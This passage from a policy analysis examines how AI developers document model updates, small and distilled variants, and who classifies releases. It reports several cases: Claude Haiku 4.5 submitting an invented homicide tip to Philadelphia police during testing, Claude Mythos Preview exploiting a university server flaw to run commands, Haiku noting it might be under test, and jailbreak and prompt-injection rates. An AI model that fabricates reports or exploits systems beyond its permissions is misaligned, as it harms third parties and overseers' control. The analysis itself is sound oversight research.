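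The report also disclosed that Sol did worse than the June model on self-harm in long simulated conversations, scoring 0.901 against 0.967, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses in live trials, and it released the model with a promise to keep monitoring. The decision somewhat resembles one in April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted a live trial over an internal warning. This time, though, the trial tracked undesirable responses instead of relying on users' approval, and OpenAI published the warning.

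The August report has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for it without publishing the score, and its emotional reliance test measures some of the same behavior. The omission is still strange in a report on an update to ChatGPT's everyday models, given GPT-4o's earlier problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI documented later updates more often, with three safety documents in 37 days for models named GPT-6 Luna. Luna first appeared in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update on October 7, with sections on mental health, invented facts and deceptive behaviour. OpenAI lists another addendum for Luna's October 29 update.

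The size of a version change doesn't reliably predict whether a model gets its own system card or an addendum to an earlier one. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in October with its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but gave GPT-6.2, the next increment, its own card in November. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological, cyber and self-improvement risks.

Unlike OpenAI with its June update, Google gave its changed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new number and a short card with new tests for severe risks. OpenAI's August report on GPT-5.6 was three times as long as Google's card and much stronger on everyday behaviour, but it relied more on older evidence about severe risks. Anthropic went further than either company on one risk, publishing a separate report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's August report is the most useful of these for someone deciding whether to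 let a teenager use a chatbot, because it includes tests based on the company's stricter standards for users under 18.

### Reports, tests or release notes

Better tests would have done the most to prevent the GPT-4o episode, since a sycophancy test that could block a launch might have stopped the update before release. But developers tend to write such tests after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did for mental health, so even a wider set of tests will always miss some new faults. Expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative doubts block a launch may therefore matter as much as any new test, although outsiders can hardly tell whether it keeps that promise.

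Release notes take very little effort to write, and they reach users on the day of the change. If OpenAI had announced in April that it was training GPT-4o on thumbs-up feedback, some outside researchers would probably have checked it for flattery right away. Notes that list only improvements are much less useful because they give readers no reason to look for faults.

A report lets readers check a developer's claim that an update is about as safe as the old version. It need not be expensive, since developers already run many of the necessary tests to look for declines in safety. In its GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI described one group of tests as mainly a check for "potentially concerning regressions". The best objection is that a company required to publish every score might run fewer tests, or avoid the ones likely to embarrass it. That temptation would be reduced if the company reran a fixed list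 of tests for each update and published the results, while remaining free to run other tests privately.

Two pages comparing the old and new scores would have been enough documentation for the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant. A similar comparison for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have helped little unless it had included a test for flattery.

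## Smaller, cheaper and distilled variants

Developers can compare an updated model with its previous version. For a smaller model, the obvious comparison is with the larger model in the same family, and developers often treat their tests of the larger model as largely sufficient for both. Mini, nano, Flash and Haiku models attract less attention than flagships, but they are cheap enough to offer for free and can reach more people.

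### The argument that a larger model covers a smaller one

The case for exempting smaller variants goes roughly like this:

1. The developer has tested the larger model and found its risks acceptable.
2. The smaller model is less capable in every dangerous area.
3. The smaller model has safeguards at least as good.
4. So the smaller model is no riskier and does not need its own report.

A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies part of this reasoning to models distilled from a parent model below High capability. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause allows a stricter version, which requires the company to check each risk separately.

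Outsiders could not confirm the first step for GPT-4.1 mini and nano, because the larger GPT-4.1 had no system card either.

The safeguards that made the larger model's risks acceptable also matter. Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safety and security measures that become stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company released that model under level 2, although its two previous models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were under level 3. Tests showing that Opus 4.1 was acceptable with level 3 safeguards could not show that Haiku 4.5 was acceptable with weaker ones. Anthropic instead compared Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model released under level 2, and found similar performance. This comparison is better because both models have the same level of safeguards.

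### Is a smaller model weaker at everything dangerous?

A smaller model is usually weaker overall than a larger one of the same generation, but it can be as good or better at particular skills. OpenAI released o4-mini together with the larger o3 in April 2025, and the security firm Pattern Labs tested both on hacking challenges. OpenAI reported that o4-mini succeeded in 34% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 29% for o3. On simulated network attacks, o4-mini succeeded in 25% and o3 in 29%. Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges, and neither solved any of the four hard ones. With so few challenges, the differences could easily be noise, but the results don't show that o4-mini was clearly safer in this area.

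Anthropic's results for Haiku 4.5 are similarly uneven. Higher scores in this table mean greater ability:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology design and planning, first task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Virology design and planning, second task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Biology questions about figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

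Haiku 4.5 also slightly outscored Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of its own generation, by 0.50 to 0.42 on one part of a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 did not pass this part reliably and that the results as a whole ruled out any need for level 3 safeguards. The judgement seems reasonable, but Anthropic could make it only because it had tested the small model.

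A model's small size becomes much weaker evidence of safety over time. Haiku 4.5 roughly matched Sonnet 4, a model from a larger class, within five months of Sonnet 4's release. METR's estimate of the length of tasks a model could complete half the time rose from about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5 to 75 minutes for o4-mini, released seven weeks later. METR had updated its set of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but model size alone probably could not have predicted them. In 2026, Google promoted Gemini 3.5 Flash as a rival to "large flagship models", according to Engadget. A company that advertises a small model this way has little basis for citing its size as evidence that it is safe.

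A small model that outperforms an old flagship may still be harmless if the old flagship was harmless. Small models become a problem when they match flagships that have reached a dangerous level of capability. If a mini model matches an older flagship that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, it needs comparable safeguards, even if the newest flagship is much more capable.

Anthropic also did not assume that a report on a large model would cover smaller ones. It based its *2025 pilot risk report* on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for extending the analysis to later models with similar capabilities and risks. It found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

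### Whether refusals survive distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small model's refusals can weaken during distillation. They tested Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, three families of open models. In each family, they used a "teacher" model with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to train a "student" with 2 to 3 billion. The students could already refuse harmful requests. The training data was a standard set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers.

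The researchers trained each student in two formats. One was plain text, and the other was the model's usual chat format, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. They then tested every student in the chat format, as a customer would use it. The table gives the largest increase they found for each student, as the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
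|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate stayed below 6% for every distilled student. A developer that ran only AdvBench might therefore have concluded that distillation had done little damage.

Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format used for the student, but their follow-up test points to the combination of student and teacher formats. On SORRY-Bench, 18.3% of harmful requests succeeded when only Gemma's student used the chat format, and 16.9% succeeded when only the teacher used it. The rate rose to 51.4% only when both used it. Under either explanation, a technical choice that customers would not see made a model much easier to misuse.

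For Gemma and Qwen, however, ordinary training on the same harmless data without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation on the tests in the table. The students also received no further safety training, which a commercial developer would normally provide. The study is good evidence that refusals do not survive automatically, but it is a weak basis for judging how safe any particular commercial mini model is.

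Even a safe teacher and training aimed at safety may not be enough to make a distilled model safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make them more resistant to jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. After training, the success rate against a small Gemma model rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and repeated runs averaged 19.7%. The rate against a Llama model rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. Resistance improved in a few languages, but only by about five to ten prompts each.

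Better distillation methods can pass on safe behaviour. *SafeSteer* (2026) adjusted a teacher model so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The paper reports that the student models acquired the teacher's safety features without its habit of refusing harmless requests. So distillation could improve or worsen a model's refusals, depending on how the developer trains it.

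Developers can also shrink a finished model by pruning it, which removes some of its weights, or by quantising it, which stores the weights less precisely. Either method changes the network that the developer tested. The old refusal scores are a reasonable first guess for the compressed model, and rerunning automated tests would show whether they still hold.

### Refusals in commercial small models

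Commercial small models have done much better than the distilled students in these experiments. OpenAI published the following results for o3 and o4-mini, where higher scores are safer:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for disallowed content | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Refusing to identify people in photos, despite tricks | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Refusing unfounded guesses about people in photos, despite tricks | 0.92 | 0.81 |

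o4-mini nearly matched o3 on ordinary refusals and jailbreaks but was noticeably weaker on photos of people. It was also slightly worse at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, which OpenAI described as usual for smaller models. On questions about people, it made up answers 48% of the time, against 33% for o3. A business building a customer service bot would want to know about these weaknesses, though none is a severe risk.

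Haiku 4.5 did better than Anthropic's larger models in some areas. It gave harmless answers to 99.4% of prohibited requests, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 and slightly more than Opus 4.1. When operating a computer, it was more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.5 to hidden instructions on web pages or in files, but only without Anthropic's extra filters. Haiku 4.5 resisted 72.2% of these attacks without the filters and 92.4% with them, compared with 78.0% and 82.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

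Anthropic also found that Haiku 4.5 occasionally answered prohibited questions about biological and radiological weapons with general information, whereas the older Haiku 3.5 refused outright. A comparison of averages would have hidden this weakness. Anthropic judged that the answers were not nearly detailed enough to be harmful, and said it was working on more consistent refusals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

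Filtering the training data may not stop a student model from acquiring unwanted traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out how such an experiment works:

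1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers or chess moves.
3. They remove any answers that refer to owls, even subtly.
4. They train a student on the remaining answers, starting from the same original model as the teacher.
5. They train a second student in the same way on answers from a model that had no instruction about owls.

If the first student then favours owls more than the second, the preference must have passed through the numbers or chess moves. The same method can test preferences for actors and politicians. It could in principle apply to a dangerous trait, so *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control what a student inherits.

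Researchers don't yet fully understand the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference shifts its internal calculations in a particular direction, which leaves traces in its answers, and that training on those answers shifts the student in a similar direction. This would help explain why the effect works mainly when the two models start from the same weights, since the traces would not have the same effect on a student that started from different ones.

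That condition makes the effect less worrying for most mini models, because a smaller network trained from scratch does not start from the larger one's weights. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's answers. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits also passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects, as a developer's distillation data probably would.

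Commercial developers train models on other models' writing. Anthropic disclosed that some of the early training data for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 included reasoning text from previous models. The developer therefore needs to test the finished model's behaviour as well as inspect the data, though the disclosure does not mean that either model inherited anything harmful. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether the student has kept the teacher's task skills and do not check whether safety traits also transferred.

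### Price and reach

Even if each use of a small model is safer, the model can do more total harm because more people use it. The figures below are invented, and they compare a paid large model with a free small one over a week:

| Illustrative figure | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 40 million |
| Share who try to write a scam | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts | 200 | 4,000 |
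| Share of attempts that get useful help | 10% | 4% |
| Successful attempts | 20 | 160 |

The small model is less than half as likely as the large model to help with each scam attempt, but it contributes to eight times as many scams. To do no more harm than the large model, it would have to help with at most 0.5% of attempts.

This comparison exaggerates the harm if the same people would otherwise have used another model. For example, if the small model replaces an older free one that helped with 6% of attempts, scams would fall from 240 to 160. Comparing a widely used small model with the model it replaces may therefore be more informative than comparing it with the flagship.

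A low price also lets one person try many more times. Suppose an attacker can afford ten attempts with a large model that succeeds 10% of the time, or a hundred with a small model that succeeds 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65% with the large model and 87% with the small one. This matters for tasks such as breaking into software, where the attacker can tell which attempt worked, but much less for biological weapons, where checking each answer could take months of laboratory work. Anthropic counts one of its hacking challenges as solved if a model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts, and it recommends Haiku 4.5 for running many copies in parallel.

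The strongest reply is that a serious attacker will pay for the best model available. That is probably true of the few people capable of causing a catastrophe, so how many people use a model matters less for the worst risks than for fraud, bad medical advice and unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours are also more likely to reach the usage limit at which a mini model takes over, so that model may handle some of the conversations that most need careful answers.

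### How developers document small models

Developers have documented small models in very different ways:

| Model | Released | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | No system card |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Card shared with o3 |
| Smaller GPT-5 models | August 2025 | Shared card, mostly in an appendix |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Own card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Own model card |
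| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Model card |

The shared system card for o3 and o4-mini works well because OpenAI ran most tests on both models and reported the results side by side, so readers can see where the smaller model is weaker. Outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, also examined both models.

OpenAI lists GPT-5's nano model as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, so a type of model that had no card in April was included in one by August. The GPT-5 card concentrates on the two large models, but its main text includes some results for the smaller ones. On a test of factual recall without web access, the large reasoning model answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. The mini version answered only 22% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers (26%) because it declined to answer more often. Someone who assumed that the mini model was simply a worse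 version of the large one would have expected more wrong answers.

Google's 2025 policy was to publish one detailed report per model family, so Flash models would share a report with Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash still had its own model card, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, appears in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns selected model cards into trading cards. Both models therefore have at least some documentation of their own, although a model card need not include full results on severe risks.

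Anthropic's 39-page card for Haiku 4.5 describes it as "not a frontier model", almost the same words OpenAI used to explain why GPT-4.1 had no card. Anthropic used the label to justify lighter testing but still published the results. It ran automated tests for biological risk and autonomy, but no trials with human participants or sessions with expert attackers. Unlike with earlier models, it did not give government evaluators access before release.

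Anthropic also relied on Sonnet 4.5 for some of its conclusions about Haiku 4.5. In about 9% of the transcripts from its main behaviour test, Haiku 4.5's output clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, which makes its good behaviour there less convincing. Anthropic had looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for signs of hidden problems but did not do the same for Haiku 4.5. It argued that urgent hidden problems were very unlikely because the two models were similar and Haiku 4.5 was less capable. This argument treats the larger model's assessment as covering the smaller one, but Anthropic applied it to one uncertain question and published enough information for readers to dispute it.

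### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing in or opening accounts, typing in personal details and sending anything destructive, but it had not told the model to leave online forms alone.

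Haiku 4.5 wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website contained no description of a suspect. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

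The incident is poor evidence that small models need more documentation, because Haiku 4.5 already had a long system card. Anthropic had also tested the model in simulated situations for high-impact actions that nobody had asked for, and it did well. Clearer instructions, a block on live forms or faster monitoring would have done more to prevent the false tip than another report. A rule requiring documentation at release would not have helped either, since the model had been public for nine months and the incident happened in Anthropic's own testing.

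The incident also doesn't show that small models behave worse than large ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with several other cases, all of which the company said had minimal real-world impact. Some involved its much larger Mythos models. In one, Claude Mythos Preview, which had a longer system card than Haiku 4.5, could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it exploited a flaw in the university's software and ran commands on the server.

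The incident suggests that a model behind the frontier can still pose a risk. Submitting a false tip took no expert knowledge of biology or hacking, only access to a web form and a task with poorly set limits. A developer that lets a cheap model act on live websites needs to know how it behaves there, regardless of what larger models can do.

### The case for shared reports

Developers can fairly object that a separate report on every variant would repeat a lot. The o3 and o4-mini card describes each test once and gives results for both models, which is easier to use than two separate cards. Anthropic shortened the Haiku 4.5 card by referring readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for detailed methods.

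They can also argue that expert time should go to the riskiest models. Anthropic said it did not examine Haiku 4.5's internals because it wanted to concentrate that work on frontier models. A trial with human participants is slow and expensive, and it would probably reveal little about a model that scores well below the danger threshold on automated tests. The same effort is likely to prevent more harm if it goes to the flagship.

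This is a convincing defence of shared reports and lighter testing, but it does not justify leaving out a small model's results altogether. Automated tests for refusals, jailbreaks and dangerous skills take little effort to repeat, and they would reveal most of the surprises described here, such as o4-mini's weakness with photos. If a small model came close to a danger threshold, or outperformed the larger version in a dangerous area, the developer would have a reason to bring in the experts.

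## Who classifies a release, and how outsiders can check

Under almost every pledge, framework and law, the company that releases a model also classifies it. Anthropic decided that Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model, and OpenAI decided the same about GPT-4.1. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis only when it determines that a new model is "significantly more capable". Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Even when the test is a fixed compute threshold, the developer normally counts its own compute. The main exception is the EU, where the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk.

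There are good reasons to let developers classify their own releases. The developer knows the model best, and a regulator that had to rule on three or four new OpenAI models a month would soon fall behind. But a company that classifies a release as minor saves itself work and possibly some embarrassment, so it matters whether outsiders can check the classification.

### What an outsider would need

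| Question in dispute | Evidence needed | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model above a compute threshold? | Training compute, including later training | Rarely |
| Is it at the frontier? | Scores for this model and its rivals on the same tests | Often, but not for secret models |
| Has an update changed it substantially? | Scores for the old and new versions, and what the developer retrained | Sometimes |
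| Do older safety results still apply? | Which version the developer last tested fully | Sometimes, in a system card |

Compute is the biggest gap in disclosure. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, grades the company's disclosures and gives it zero for the compute used in its final training run, the length of the run, the number and type of chips, and the amount of data. Even a compute figure rounded to one significant digit would have earned the point. Such a figure would settle most disputes over whether a model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations, except for models very close to it.

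### Estimating compute and ranking models

Without a published figure, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieved in practice. The inputs below are invented, for chips that can do 10^15 operations a second:

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
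| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Share of top speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Total operations | 2.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

None of the guesses is wildly uncertain, but together they make the highest total nearly seven times the lowest. The model is clearly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but nobody could say whether it is above California's. Another common method multiplies the number of parameters by the training tokens and by six, but developers of closed models usually keep both figures secret too. Nathan Lambert's estimate for GPT-4.5 implies about twice California's threshold, so the model would be below it if the true figure were less than half his estimate.

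Outsiders have better evidence on whether a model is at the frontier in the relative sense, because they can run benchmarks themselves. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can show that a model is far behind the leaders, but it is much less reliable when scores are close.

Estimates based on the index can have wide margins of error. In its work at Anthropic, METR used the company's version of the index to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. Its best estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Ranking two models is easier than measuring a trend,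 but the ranking also depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

### Detecting a changed model behind the same name

An outsider can find out whether a model has changed without knowing anything about its training. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: could two sets of answers have come from the same model? Their test works like this:

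1. Choose some prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference model and ten from the API, which makes 250 answers from each. The answers were up to 50 tokens long.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
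4. Average these matches within the first set, within the second set and between the two sets. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Find out how large a result chance alone would produce, for example by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the sets and recalculating.

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two API answers match in 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 9. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the models were identical, all three averages would be close to 12 and the result would be close to zero. If three in 1,000 shuffles gave a result of 8 or more, the model behind the API would almost certainly be different from the reference model.

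At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in its text). It was much less likely to detect a mild loss of numerical precision.

The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to updates. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. It worked even when the model was trained on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. Developers usually do far more post-training than that, so the test should detect many updates that keep the old name.

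The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed any changes that would affect the answers.

Llama's weights are public, so anyone can produce the reference answers. For a closed model such as GPT-5.5 Instant, an outsider has to save answers from the API before the update and compare them with later ones. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year for a model that never changed. A 1% rate would cut that to about one every two years, but the test would miss more real changes.

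Later work was less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same test on quantised versions of smaller models, also with 50-token answers. The chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what luck alone would produce in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also found that two copies of the same model could look quite different when run on different software, so an alarm might mean only that a company had changed how it runs the model.

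*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, which compares one answer from the API with about 100 from a local copy of the model. It checks how highly the local copy ranks the tokens the API chose. If the models are the same, the API's choices should be spread evenly across the local copy's range. The method needs the local copy's probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT or Claude models, whose weights are secret.

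Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a model's answers had changed, not whether the change mattered for safety. A test run before and after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might well have detected a change, but it might also have detected one if an update had just made the model use more bullet points. Gao and colleagues found that the difference between two models' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on coding problems.

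An outsider could test safety more directly by comparing something narrower, such as whether each answer is a refusal, but this takes more data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 95% to 90%, a tester would need roughly 430 answers from each version. The tester would also have to guess in advance which behaviour might have changed, and OpenAI failed to anticipate the change in flattery when it ran its own launch tests. A sensible approach would be to run the general test often, since it needs less data, and to run specific safety tests whenever it detects a change.

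### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. The company is giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish their conclusions, instead of publishing everything relevant to its safety work itself. Six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

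This arrangement has already led to a dispute over a classification. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, so a doubled rate means 81-fold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

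METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, which in the policy's example would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

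Outsiders still cannot check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public has a valuable second opinion from people who saw the data, but has to trust them.

Anthropic's classification also affects whether an outside review is compulsory. Its policy requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company's own leaders and governing bodies judge whether the redactions are significant. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, and the voluntary arrangement with METR goes further than the policy requires. Still,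 a company should not be able to avoid a compulsory review by relying on its own unchecked judgement.

It is less clear whether METR's job includes reviewing decisions not to publish a report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". That wording seems broad enough to cover Anthropic's commitments to publish. But METR's October and November reviews concern misalignment and automated research, not which releases got a system card.

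Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewers could notice a missing Risk Report, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes", so they probably would not question Anthropic's judgement that a model was not significantly more capable.

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can end its access at any time. The objection about access is the hardest to answer. On independence, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic and took no payment for the research assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. A team that size could not review every update, but it could check a sample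 of the decisions not to publish.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced four outside assessors on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. Each assessor has a specific subject:

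| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
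| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with a handful of models |

None of the four assessments covers how OpenAI decides which releases get a system card. Transluce comes closest, because it will examine what OpenAI's tests cover and could find that they missed something important. But an update like the one to GPT-5.5 Instant in June would probably fall outside all four, which focus on alignment and on models in training or internal use.

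The terms also limit what the assessors can tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. If OpenAI justified a thin report by pointing to a stronger internal-only model, Transluce might know whether the comparison was fair but be unable to publish its judgment. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

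Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which helps readers see where to ask more questions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A similar exercise could check whether a company had compared a new release with the right model, but it would need to cover smaller models and updates as well as the most capable models.

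### Staff reports and false statements

Employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test or described a large change as a small one. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) confirms that staff can report concerns to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. The policy also promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, which matters because that officer also interprets the policy. These channels work best when a company has broken a clear rule, since an employee who merely disagrees about whether an update was "significant" has much less to report.

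California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that invented test results would likely violate this ban. One that called a model "not a frontier model" could usually cite a definition of the term that made the statement true. A company that released an update without mentioning its risks would have made no statement for a regulator to challenge.

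## Proposed criteria for releases that need documentation

Words such as "significant" and "substantially" let a company decide for itself which releases they cover. Researchers, policy groups and companies have suggested more specific conditions, though few say exactly where the line should fall. The list below turns each idea into a rule that someone could apply, with illustrative numbers where the proposals have none. A developer would owe a full system card in these cases:

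- **Compute:** the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.
- **Capability gain:** it scores at least ten points higher than the last general model the developer documented, on any of an agreed list of tests.
- **Weights:** its weights differ from those of every model the developer has documented.
- **New uses:** it handles a new kind of input or output, gains a tool, or opens to people who could not use it before.
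- **Safeguards:** the developer has changed a filter or similar protection, or the model refuses harmful requests measurably less often than the one it replaces.
- **Users:** more than 45 million people use it in a month.
- **Calendar:** six months have passed since the developer last reported on the models it has in use.

### Who supports which rule

California already uses a version of the compute rule, and New York will from January 2027. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the usual argument that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects that lawmakers would have to keep updating the threshold as algorithms become more efficient. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the approach suited a period when developers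 improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, because regulators could track the chips and energy and roughly predict the result.

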